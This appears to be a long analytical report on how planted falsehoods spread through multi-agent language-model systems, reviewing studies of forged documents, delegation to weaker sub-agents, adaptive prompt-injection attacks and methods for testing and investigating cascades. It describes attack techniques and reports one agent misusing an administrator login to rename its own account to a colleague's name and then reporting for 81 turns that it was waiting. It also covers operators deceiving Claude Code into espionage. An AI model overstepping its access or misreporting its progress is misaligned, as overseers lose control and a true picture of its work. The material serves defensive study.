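The damage seems to come from summarising, not from handing the work to a new agent. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a fresh agent that received the complete record of earlier work did about as well as the agent that had done the work. Most of the loss came from compressing the record repeatedly. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that claims kept their meaning better through five stages when each claim was passed on with its source and evidence. That system doesn't check whether a claim is true, so it would pass on the false payment terms intact, along with the fact that they came from an unsigned note.

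### A strong model behind a weaker reader

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested whether delegation exposes a system to forgeries that its strongest model would catch. They wrote 180 fictional facts, such as who designed a certain treaty, so that no model could know the answers from training. Each fact had a genuine record in a store of files and a question with two possible answers. The researchers added forged records that supported the wrong answer and left the genuine record in place. All but one kind of forged record had the same two warning signs: a date earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct, and no catalogue line, which every genuine record had.

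A run counted as a failure only if the system answered correctly without the forgery but gave the forger's answer when it was present. The tests covered two commercial coding agents. Claude Code used Claude Opus 5 as the orchestrator and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the weaker sub-agent, while OpenAI's Codex used GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra. Wang and Mannby also wrote a small program that could run other pairs of models. The strong model either searched the files itself or had to rely on a sub-agent's report.

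| System and forgery | Strong model reads | Weak model reads | Strong model delegates to weak one | Strong model delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, annotation | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code, combined | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
| Codex, annotation | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Own program, repetition | 0/540 | not tested | 553/900 | 11/540 |

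The annotation is a note in which a senior archivist claims that people have misread the record. In the repetition forgery, several later sources repeat the false answer. The combined forgery uses both and adds a purported correction to the record.

With the combined forgery, delegation raised Claude Code's failures from 1 to 75. Haiku failed on 136 facts when it worked alone, so Opus 5 still stopped some errors. The paper's title fits the annotation results well, since 20 failures is close to Haiku's 22, but it fits the combined forgery less well, because 75 is only slightly closer to 136 than to 1.

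The questions a sub-agent gets wrong are a poor guide to the ones the whole system will get wrong. Of the 136 facts that Haiku got wrong when working alone, Claude Code got 57 wrong, almost exactly the number expected if the two sets of failures were unrelated. It also failed on 18 facts that Haiku had answered correctly. Chance explains some of this, because repeated runs on the same fact disagreed 13 per cent of the time across the study. In Codex, the two sets of failures overlapped a little more than chance would predict.

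### Was it the delegation or the weaker model?

Delegation could cause wrong answers merely because summaries lose information. Wang and Mannby checked this by repeating the delegated task with clean files, and neither product failed on any of the 180 facts. When they had strong models delegate to equally strong ones, failures stayed close to zero, as the last column of the table shows. In their own program, five pairs with a weaker sub-agent failed on between 92 and 148 of the 180 facts, while three equally matched pairs failed on between one and six. The failure therefore needed both a forgery and a sub-agent too weak to detect it.

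The two arrangements also used different instructions. A strong model that read the files itself had to choose between two named candidates. When it delegated the reading, it wrote its own instructions, asking the sub-agent to summarise the files. This open request might give the sub-agent less reason to compare conflicting records. To test this, Wang and Mannby gave the sub-agent the original question word for word. They could do so only in their own program, because the commercial products don't allow it, and the paper gives no separate failure count for this control. But the orchestrators in the equal-model test also wrote their own instructions and rarely failed, so loose instructions alone can't explain the result, though such instructions may do more harm to a weaker reader.

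The researchers forced the orchestrators to delegate by removing Opus 5's file tools and telling GPT-5.6-Sol not to read the files. In ordinary use, an orchestrator that doubted a report could open the file, so the figures measure what happens when it relies on the report, not how often it would. Smaller tests with an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive showed the same pattern, with no failures in 59 direct readings and 32 failures in 60 delegated ones. The attack didn't work in a code repository.

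### Forgeries that fooled the strong models too

Wang and Mannby emphasise that strong models reading for themselves failed only twice in 1,080 trials. That total covers the four combinations in the table above but leaves out seven others, some of which easily fooled the strong models.

| System and forgery | Strong model reads | Strong model delegates to weak one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31/180 | 128/180 |
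| Claude Code, correction notice without warning signs | 175/180 | 173/180 |
| Codex, correction notice | 172/180 | 180/180 |
| Codex, correction notice without warning signs | 180/180 | 180/180 |
| Codex, combined | 99/180 | 122/180 |
| Codex, repetition | 0/180 | 0/180 |
| Own program, combined | 27/180 | 149/180 |

Over all eleven combinations, strong models that read the files themselves failed in 686 of 2,340 trials, or 29 per cent. This share depends on which forgeries the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict the risk elsewhere, but it shows that direct reading by a strong model is not safe in general. Delegation causes harm when the sub-agent misses a forgery that a careful reader would catch. If the false supplier note has a plausible date and signature, a better sub-agent may not help.

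The weakest agent is also hard to identify in advance. In simulated tests of 18 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol adopted the claim in a forged document every time, while Haiku 4.5 did so in 26 per cent of trials. When another agent merely asserted the wrong answer, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol never adopted it, but Haiku did in 28 per cent of trials. Across all 18 models, those that were better at resisting one kind of attack tended to be worse at resisting the other. A company that ranks its models by general ability may therefore choose one that is easily misled by forged documents to read its files.

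### What the report failed to pass on

Claude Code exposes the sub-agent's messages, so Wang and Mannby could read what Haiku told Opus 5. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgery itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs. Haiku mentioned this problem in only 96 of its 180 reports. Opus 5 then gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs where Haiku had left the problem out, and in 21 of the 96 where Haiku had mentioned it.

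The missing warning can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 failed far more often after a report with the warning than after reading the file itself. With the annotation forgery, the warning made no clear difference. Opus 5 failed in 16 of 125 runs without it and in 4 of 55 with it, a gap that chance could easily produce. Haiku also chose whether to mention the missing provenance, and it may have been more sceptical to begin with in the runs where it did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warning.

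How a false report reached a model also affected whether the model accepted it. Models accepted the report in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, and in 18 of 39 when the identical text arrived as a message from a fellow agent.

Wang and Mannby also hypothesize that an orchestrator that delegates can still verify a claim but no longer has an occasion to do so. Consistent with this, Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns using tools with the combined forgery when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The failure of the attack in the code repository also fits, since an agent can check a claim about code with a single search. But an orchestrator that delegates the reading will take fewer turns whatever the reason for its mistakes. Wang and Mannby have not run a proper test, which would keep the delegation and then force or forbid one look at the original record.

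### When the report is all there is

A separate experiment followed an error one step further. An attacking agent tried to mislead a worker, which then reported its conclusion to an *aggregator*, a model that turns other agents' reports into a final answer. The aggregator saw neither the source nor the attack. The researchers simulated this in prompts, without real files.

The experiment tested five aggregators, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. They made no mistakes in 780 runs when given an honest worker's output, but when the attacker had fooled the worker, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 runs. Adding the original source to the aggregator's context eliminated these errors, even though the workers were still wrong.

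Despite the 99 per cent rate, it was reasonable for the aggregator to trust the report, because honest workers had always been right and it had no other account of the facts to compare. The experiment shows that a model's ability matters little in that position.

### True statements that suggest a false conclusion

Keeping the sources wouldn't help much if an agent drew a false conclusion from true ones. Suppose the supplier's file accurately states that the supplier offered 90-day payment terms to several customers in May and signed a new agreement with the company that month. The new agreement covers only delivery times, but an agent that reads the two statements together may conclude that the company now has 90 days to pay.

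Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, studied attacks of this kind. Let *E* be a set of statements that are each consistent with the facts, *H*ᵣ the real explanation and *H*𝒇 a false one. The attack succeeds if the reader's beliefs satisfy

P(*H*𝒇 | *E*) > P(*H*ᵣ | *E*).

The reader supplies the false connection, so a fact-checker who takes the statements one at a time will find nothing to correct.

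Hu and colleagues used real social media posts about six news events. The attack selected posts that annotators had marked as true or as not being rumours, and arranged them so that together they suggested a particular rumour. Models acting as neutral analysts, five for each rumour, then read the feed. Each drew its own conclusions before it had to say whether the rumour was true.

The eight commercial models accepted the rumours in 74.4 per cent of cases on average and the six open ones in 70.6 per cent. Individual models ranged from 42.4 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5 per cent for the older Claude 3 Haiku. The choice and order of the posts caused much of the effect. On one event, a simpler method of selecting and arranging them lowered acceptance from 77.0 to 26.8 per cent.

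A second stage then either took a majority vote among the five analysts or passed their reports to another model to judge. Both methods accepted the rumour in more than 60 per cent of cases. The vote gave little protection because all five analysts had read the same feed, so their conclusions weren't independent. The judge, unlike the aggregators in the chain experiment, could also see the original posts, but it did only modestly better, since any single post it checked would have supported the rumour.

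Some of the target rumours were unverified rather than known to be false, so a few of the "deceived" models may have believed something true. Asking directly about a rumour may also have prompted some models to agree with it. The judge was a small open model, and the commercial models used as analysts are now old. Hu and colleagues argue that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable, but they have little evidence for this. Step-by-step prompts raised acceptance by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points in two small models on one event, and the paper's commercial models showed the opposite trend.

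### When a later agent repairs the error

Adding an agent to the chain also adds a chance to catch a mistake. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three possible outcomes of a handoff: the receiving agent may pass on an error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier model of recovery within one line of reasoning, except that a second agent makes the correction.

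A review step can help one system and harm another, depending on how often the first agent is wrong. Consider a hypothetical reviewer that corrects 30 per cent of errors and spoils 5 per cent of correct answers. If the first agent is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the reviewer misses errors in 14 per cent of all answers and introduces them in another 4 per cent, so the overall error rate falls to 18 per cent. If the first agent is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 8 per cent.

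In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked individual claims as agents revised one another's answers. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims, which runs from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (wholly unsupported), fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

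Agents corrected 35.2 per cent of individual claims and made another 19.4 per cent less wrong. They left 21.3 per cent as unsupported as before and made 7.3 per cent worse. They deleted 11.4 per cent, which lowers the error score without correcting anything, and damaged or needlessly removed 3.8 per cent that had been correct. This helps explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the error score improved.

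The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the agents in these chains were different models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. For instance, LLaMA's overall score matches that of the last agent in the three-agent chains to six decimal places. The fall in scores along the chain therefore reflects both repair and differences between the models. It is fairer to compare the same model in two positions. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first, and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last in separate runs with the order changed. Repair still seems to occur, but on this comparison it accounts for a drop of 0.08 to 0.09 instead of 0.15.

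No attacker took part in these chains. The design included runs with deliberately inserted errors, but the paper doesn't report their results separately. The models had also learned about the subjects in training, so a later agent could recognise a false claim about photosynthesis without a document, but would need one to recognise a false payment term.

An agent may not use the right evidence even when it is in its context. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave five models a question, the material needed to answer it, and a message from an earlier agent. In 2,667 cases, the receiving model could answer correctly from the material alone. With the message added, it answered incorrectly in 297 of those cases (11 per cent). The rate reached 32 per cent for one combination of model and task.

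In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers examined, the receiving model had switched to the earlier agent's specific wrong answer, so the receivers weren't merely distracted. In a sample of their written reasoning, two of the models typically cited the right evidence and then followed the message anyway. The effect persisted when a model answered before seeing the message, and when it was instructed to put the evidence first. On the task with enough data for a firm comparison, it made no difference whether the message was labelled as a teammate's answer or as unverified tool output. Wang and Mannby did find a difference between routes, but they changed how the text reached the model, while Gong and colleagues changed only the label, and their receivers also had the evidence available.

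The messages also helped receivers, and over all the questions where receivers had evidence, the help and harm nearly cancelled out. Even a wrong message could help. In one set of 87 questions that Kimi K2.6 had answered wrongly, its messages lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 percentage points on the 18 questions that the receiver could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. Kimi's reasoning often included the right answer before reaching the wrong one, so a system that discards every message with a wrong conclusion would lose this help.

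In groups whose agents read each other's messages over several rounds, repair has to keep pace with repetition. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes this with a condition from the mathematics of epidemics. An error grows in its early stages if

*β* × *ρ*(*A*) > *δ*,

where *β* is the rate at which one agent passes the error to another, *δ* is the rate at which agents correct it, and *ρ*(*A*) measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads every other, *ρ*(*A*) is one less than the number of agents. With *β* at 0.1 and *δ* at 0.2, an error would tend to die out between two agents, where 0.1 is less than 0.2, and spread among four, where 0.3 is more. For a one-way chain *ρ*(*A*) is zero, so the condition never holds, although an error can still travel from one end to the other. In the paper's tests, a plainly stated falsehood had almost no effect in most settings, while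 one that fitted the sender's expected role did far more damage.

An agent's tendencies can thus help predict how the group will behave. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how single agents responded to errors in their input and used this to predict how conditions would rank by harm to the final answer. Over six workflows, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the same order. A simpler statistical prediction reached 0.47.

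Errors are harder to correct later on. *From Spark to Fire* found that corrections helped less as false material built up in the agents' contexts. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examined pipelines for financial figures in which each agent received only the previous agent's text, without sources. A check at the end lowered the share of surviving errors from 60.7 to 58.4 per cent. According to the paper, the gain was small because the earlier agents' rewriting had removed the information that a checker would need. In the cash forecast, the sub-agent that reads the supplier's file is the last agent with both the note and the signed contract in its context.

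## Testing a system for cascades

A company can measure how often its cash-forecast system would pass on a false supplier note by adding false notes to copies of its files and comparing the results with runs without them.

### Running each task with and without the falsehood

The tester first collects tasks with known answers, such as supplier files for which an accountant has worked out the due date and the July balance. Private or invented facts work best, because a model can't recall them from training. Some files should include the signed contract, which would let the system correct the note, and others should omit it.

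The system then does each task with clean files and again with the false note added, using the same model, instructions and tools. A third run with a harmless note of the same length shows whether extra text alone causes errors. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) used a benchmark of 275 runs across five agent systems, in which runs with a broken tool or corrupted output were paired with fault-free runs on the same input. Language models diagnosed some kinds of fault better when they were also given the fault-free run.

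In each run, the tester records whether the first reader opened the file containing the note and whether it adopted the falsehood. The sub-agent that reads supplier files has adopted the falsehood if it reports the terms as 90 days, but not if it quotes the note and warns that the contract contradicts it. A probe could provide a second check, though Kale and Vishwanath found that probes often flag harmless text.

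The tester also records errors at every later stage: the due date in the accounts, the July balance and the email to the purchasing manager. Yu and colleagues studied six multi-agent workflows and compared every agent's input and output across the matched runs. This comparison shows whether an agent received a false figure or introduced it. Finally, the tester removes the falsehood and checks whether the later errors stop.

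Where the tester plants the falsehood affects what the test measures. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, false information lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points when it reached every agent that read the shared input, and by about 2 to 4 points when it reached only one agent. The larger drop is poor evidence of a cascade, because many of the agents had read the falsehood themselves.

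### Why the final error rate is not enough

Suppose that 34 per cent of the system's answers are wrong when the files contain false notes. Some of those answers might have been wrong anyway, so the tester subtracts the error rate on clean files:

excess error = P(wrong | planted) − P(wrong | clean).

Excess error shows how much harm the notes did, but not how they did it. To see whether the harm passed through the first reader, the tester calculates

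propagation = P(later stage wrong | first reader fooled)

and compares it with the same probability when the first reader was not fooled. The table gives invented results for 200 tasks.

| Condition | Tasks | Wrong final answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean files | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| False note planted | 200 | 68 | 34% |
| False note planted, first reader fooled | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| False note planted, first reader not fooled | 120 | 8 | 7% |

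Excess error is 34 − 4 = 30 percentage points. Propagation is 75 per cent (60 out of 80), compared with about 7 per cent (8 out of 120) when the first reader resisted.

If the same 68 failures had been split between 27 of the 80 fooled runs and 41 of the other 120, both failure rates would be about 34 per cent. Excess error would still be 30 points, but the final answer would no longer depend on whether the note fooled the first reader. The note would probably be reaching the later agents by another route.

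A low final error rate can also hide how often a system adopts false context. If a reviewing agent corrected nearly all the false due dates, excess error would be close to zero even though the first reader adopted the falsehood in 40 per cent of tasks. The company might then drop the reviewer to save money and learn of the problem only when errors appeared in its real forecasts.

The chain experiment by Wang and Mannby allows the same comparison. When an attack caused a worker to make an error, the aggregator almost always repeated it. But the published rates imply that the aggregators made no mistakes in the 23 attacked runs in which the worker resisted the attack.

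### Tasks the system would have failed anyway

Comparing results task by task gives more detail than comparing totals. Suppose that, of the eight tasks that failed with clean files, five also failed with the false note and three succeeded. Then 63 of the 68 failures with the note were on tasks that had succeeded with clean files. The net change is 63 − 3 = 60 more failures, which again gives 30 points.

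The three improvements show that results vary by chance. If the note had no effect, a task whose result changed would be equally likely to improve or get worse. McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split as uneven as 63 to 3 in that case, which is less than one in a trillion.

Some studies, such as Wang and Mannby's, count only tasks that the system first got right. This excludes tasks that are always too hard, but it keeps tasks that the system got right by luck and might fail next time even without a falsehood. If two clean runs disagreed on 13 per cent of tasks, about half of those tasks would go from right to wrong, so the tester would wrongly blame the false note for failures in 6 or 7 per cent of all tasks. The tester can measure this effect by running every task a second time without the note.

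*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined 60,000 runs and found that scores from a single pass through a benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature zero, a setting meant to make the model choose its most probable token every time. If a system is tested once with a falsehood in its context and once without, an error rate three points higher with the falsehood is therefore weak evidence that the falsehood had any effect.

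### Removing the falsehood

The gap between 75 and 7 per cent is still only an association. The note might fool the first reader mainly in long, disorganised files, where later agents might make more mistakes anyway. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished transcript cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. Testing this requires changing the suspected cause and running the system again. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a method that changes one step, reruns everything after it with the same model, and compares how often each outcome occurs.

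In the example, the tester would take the 80 runs in which the note fooled the first reader, change "90 days" to "30 days" in that reader's report, and rerun the later stages. If the number of wrong answers falls from 60 to about five, the errors depended on the report. If 20 remain, the later agents may be getting the false terms from somewhere else, such as a saved memory. Deleting the note and rerunning the whole task tests whether the note caused the errors by any route. To test for lasting damage, the tester can delete the note after the system has saved the false due date and then give the system a new task.

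Reruns sometimes succeed by luck, so the tester also needs to rerun the later stages with the report unchanged. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset of failures in which running the agents again repaired 6.90 per cent. It therefore measures causal repair as the success rate with the corrected report minus the success rate with the original. If 54 of the 60 failures are repaired with the corrected report and six with the original, the correction accounts for 80 of the 90 percentage points.

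Trying several corrections and keeping the best result makes a lucky success more likely. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If each rerun had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, five reruns would produce at least one lucky success 41 per cent of the time. *CausalFlow*'s reruns avoid this problem where a program such as a Python interpreter can carry them out deterministically, but many agents' actions can't be repeated so exactly.

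Yu and colleagues tested repair on six workflows in which they had disabled selected agents. Disabling the agents lowered accuracy from about 0.32 to 0.17, and restoring the original instructions of one agent, chosen by their method, raised it to about 0.31. The experiment shows that a repair at one point can undo most of the damage to the final answers, although a disabled agent differs from one that has adopted a falsehood.

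### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a system adopts none of 180 planted falsehoods. If its true adoption rate were 2 per cent, the chance of this result would be

(1 − 0.02)¹⁸⁰ = 0.026,

or about one in 38. That is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to rule out a rate of 2 per cent by the usual standard. Wang and Mannby accordingly give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 2.0 per cent for the attack that failed in all 180 trials against Codex. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated studies, would include the true value in the stated share of them.

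When there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3.7 divided by the number of trials. With 780 trials, the limit is 0.47 per cent, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,700 trials without a failure.

The textbook formula for a confidence interval breaks down here. It sets the margin of error at

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of trials. With no failures, *p* is zero and so is the margin, as if 180 trials had proved that the system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. In their simulations with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions.

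For the invented results, the Wilson interval for the propagation rate is 65 to 83 per cent when the first reader was fooled. When it was not, the interval for the corresponding error rate is 3 to 13 per cent. These intervals are far apart, so 200 tasks are enough to show a large difference. Measuring a rare failure precisely would take more tasks.

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks consist of ten questions about each of 20 supplier files, a reader that misunderstands one file may get all ten questions wrong. The test then provides much less information than 200 separate files would. Bowyer and colleagues found that even a common correction for such clusters produced inaccurate intervals when the dataset was small. Running each task five times gives a better measure of performance on those tasks, but it doesn't add new tasks.

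A rate that seems low for one document can become a high risk over many. If a system adopts 2 per cent of planted falsehoods and reads 100 documents that each contain one, the chance of at least one adoption is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87,

or 87 per cent, provided the outcomes are independent. With 100 copies of the same forgery, the system might resist all of them or adopt them all. If only one of the 100 documents contains a falsehood, the chance is just 2 per cent. The 2 per cent from the 180 trials is also the top of a range, so 87 per cent is a risk that the test failed to rule out, not a forecast.

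### The CHARM test set

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) tests CHARM, a system that monitors agents for cascading errors as they search documents and reason in stages. Mishra built a test set of 200 altered runs, with 50 examples of each of four kinds of injected error.

| Kind of cascade | What Mishra changed |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Replaced the top search result with a similar but false document |
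| Inference | Kept the search results correct and added a misleading cue before the model's reasoning |
| Context poisoning | Added false passages to the document collection, designed so that a search would find them |
| Confidence inflation | Removed hedges such as "possibly" from the output of a stage |

The four kinds are useful because each introduces the error at a different point. A test that only replaces documents would miss an agent that reads correctly but reasons badly. The last kind is less clear-cut because removing "possibly" from a true statement makes it more confident but not false.

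Mishra confirmed that the injected error had produced a detectable cascade in each of the 200 runs. The set is therefore suitable for testing an alarm, but not for measuring how often an injected error leads to a cascade, and it may leave out the cascades that are hardest to detect. All the questions came from HotpotQA, a collection based on Wikipedia, so a model may know some of the answers from training. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, generated all the runs.

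The results are also imprecise because there are only 50 cases of each kind. If an alarm caught 45 of the 50 cases of one kind, the Wilson interval for its detection rate would run from 79 to 96 per cent. CHARM flagged 91.2 per cent of the 200 runs, but the rate fell to 84.1 per cent when Mishra added three similar but false documents to each run.

Mishra also tried CHARM on 50 HotpotQA runs that had failed without any injected error. CHARM flagged 38, and a manual review found signs of a cascade in 34 of these. In the 12 it missed, the error had appeared only in the final stage. The review looked for reasoning that was consistent with an earlier error, but did not involve correcting that error and rerunning the task, so it could not show that the error caused the failure. Mishra acknowledges the same weakness in CHARM's propagation estimates, which count errors at neighbouring stages as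 transmission even though they might be coincidental.

### Why a fixed set of attacks can overstate safety

A fixed test set can miss failures that an attacker would find by trying a different approach. Wang and Mannby's results for Codex show that a test using only repeated false sources would have found no failures in its strong model, even though that model nearly always accepted a forged correction notice.

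Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules) in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Published attack success rates were near zero for most of them. The researchers used *adaptive attacks*, which target a particular defence and use the results of earlier attempts to shape later ones. These succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Attacks on two defences that add wording to the prompt succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time on a standard test set, but more than 95 per cent of the time when the attacks were adaptive.

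Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and compared their results with an automated search on a selection of the same scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of these scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These figures don't mean that nine out of ten ordinary attacks would succeed. The attackers could make many attempts, and an attack that works only 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. They also had ample computing power and, against some defences, could see how suspicious a detector rated each attempt. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests measured whether models followed hostile instructions or produced harmful content, not whether they accepted false facts as true. But the fixed tests failed because developers can tune a system to resist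 known examples while attackers can write new ones, and that applies to false facts too.

An adaptive test for the cash forecast would vary the note's wording, apparent author, date and supporting documents, and keep the versions that fool the first reader most often. The tester should then measure the best version on new tasks, because luck probably inflated its score on the tasks used to choose it. For example, if 50 versions each have a true success rate of 10 per cent and the tester tries each on 20 tasks, the best will probably appear to succeed 25 or 30 per cent of the time by luck alone.

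### Graders that make the same mistake

Many tests use a language model to decide whether an answer is right, and this grader can be misled by the planted falsehood too. If it reads the supplier's file to check the due date, it may accept 30 August because the note says 90 days. In the worked example, a grader that accepted half of the 60 wrong answers from fooled runs would record 38 failures instead of 68. Measured excess error would fall from 30 points to 15, and the system would seem safer than it is.

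A grader should therefore have the known answer and no access to the planted text. For a date or a balance, a short program can compare the system's answer with the known one, so no model is needed. Longer answers are harder to grade. Even without access to the planted text, a grader may share blind spots with the model it grades. Jamshidi and colleagues note this concern about model-based evaluation.

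Graders can also overestimate how often errors spread. *AgentCheck* (2026) alters the responses that tools return to an agent, then asks a grader model whether the fault affected the rest of the run. The grader reported propagation in 52 per cent of runs on average, but the paper treats this as an upper bound because the grader may report propagation where there is none.

Yu and colleagues checked their graders on 200 pairs of runs. They used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 as references, each with two differently worded prompts, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the two reference models was 0.93 on changes in factual errors and 0.75 on hallucinations. Cheaper candidate graders' agreement with the combined reference was 0.87 and 0.60, respectively. Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this check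 doesn't validate the scores behind their earlier predictions of how errors spread.

People can check a sample of the grades without knowing which runs contained the falsehood. The sample should include answers the grader marked right as well as those it marked wrong, because a grader that has adopted the falsehood will mark the resulting errors as right.

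## Working out what happened after a real failure

After a real failure, an investigator has only the damage and the agent's log, which records the text the agent received, the reasoning it wrote and the actions it took. Unlike a tester who plants a false note, the investigator does not know the source of the error and has to work backwards to find out whether a falsehood caused the damage and what else the falsehood affected.

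### Reading the log backwards

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* sets out a form for investigating failures and illustrates it with a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It used an administrator's login for the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a different colleague its question, addressed to Alex, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent had not copied any code when the run ended after 22 minutes.

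The table adapts the form into five steps and applies them to this run.

| Step | What to write down | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the visible failure | The line where the wrong answer or action became final, or where the run stopped | The run ends with no code copied and no server running |
| 2. Trace the false belief back | The first line that states or assumes it, and what led to that line | The agent assumes that it has asked Alex; this follows from its decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory |
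| 3. List each reuse | Every later line, file, message or action that relies on the belief | 81 turns of waiting |
| 4. Find evidence against it | Where the evidence appeared and what the agent did with it | Two results showed the mistake, and the agent responded to neither |
| 5. Sort the effects | What a restart would undo, what needs separate repair, and what nobody can take back | Someone has to rename the account; the message has already gone to the wrong person |

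In the cash forecast, the investigator would trace the email that approved the £30,000 order back through the July balance and the due date to the supplier's note. Searching the log for "90 days" would find the note but miss the £55,000 balance, so the investigator has to look for every form the false information took.

The form marks each link between two events as observed, supported by an intervention such as a rerun, or only hypothesised. This matters because when two lines contain the same false date, both dates may have come from a third line, without either line causing the error in the other.

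The investigator records whether an agent used the contrary evidence, acknowledged it but carried on, had it in its context without mentioning it, or never received it. Supplying the evidence, such as a signed contract, may solve the problem if the agent never received it, but another copy probably won't help if the agent had it and ignored it.

The investigator should list what the agent did before anyone restarts it, because a restart does not undo sent email, payments or changes to accounts.

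### Where 95 failures began

The study applied its form to 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions that test general-purpose assistants. In those 88, the error that led to the failure began a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. The failure typically became visible after a further 67 per cent of the run. In a run of 33 steps, the error would begin at about step 6 and the failure would become visible about 22 steps later.

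In each Who&When run, people had already marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The study placed the origin of the failure at the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Where it was earlier, the wrong assumption was usually already in a plan or list of facts, and the marked step only acted on it. Where it was later, the agents had usually repaired the marked mistake, and a different one had caused the failure. An investigator who stops at the first obvious mistake can therefore miss an origin that is earlier or later in the log. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so there may be more than one origin.

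As described earlier, 72 per cent of the runs contained contrary evidence, and no agent acted on it in 88 per cent of those. No response removed the false state. In 32 runs, the evidence was present before the error. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had spread to state the agents shared.

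None of these runs had an attacker, and most of the errors were the agents' own. In 42 per cent of runs an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26 per cent it invented a fact, a result or a check. A planted falsehood begins in someone else's text, possibly before the run starts, and an attacker can choose one that nothing in the files contradicts. The 18 and 72 per cent figures therefore don't predict where a planted falsehood would appear or how often evidence would expose it. When a falsehood was planted, the investigator also has to look beyond the log to find out who wrote the text.

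Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate copy reading each one. The study has no measure of agreement with human annotators, and Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the runs. Every figure that depends on judgement is therefore less reliable, including those for where an error began and whether a line contradicted it. Claude might also miss the same evidence that the agents missed. Nobody reran the tasks, so whether restoring the agent would have been enough is also a judgement. The figure of 35 is probably too high for agents that send email or move money, since in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

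A text search of the original Who&When logs, done without relying on the annotator, showed that 26 of the 58 runs of one system had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the software around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The crash had stopped the orchestrator, but the collection's labels attributed the failure to a different agent in 21 of these 25 runs. An investigator should therefore check where the final answer came from before looking for a false belief behind it.

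### What GTG-1002 told Claude

The public rarely sees the log of a real incident. A company's account of the incident can still be useful if the reader distinguishes between what happened, what the company infers, and what outsiders can't check.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also split the work into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main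 steps.

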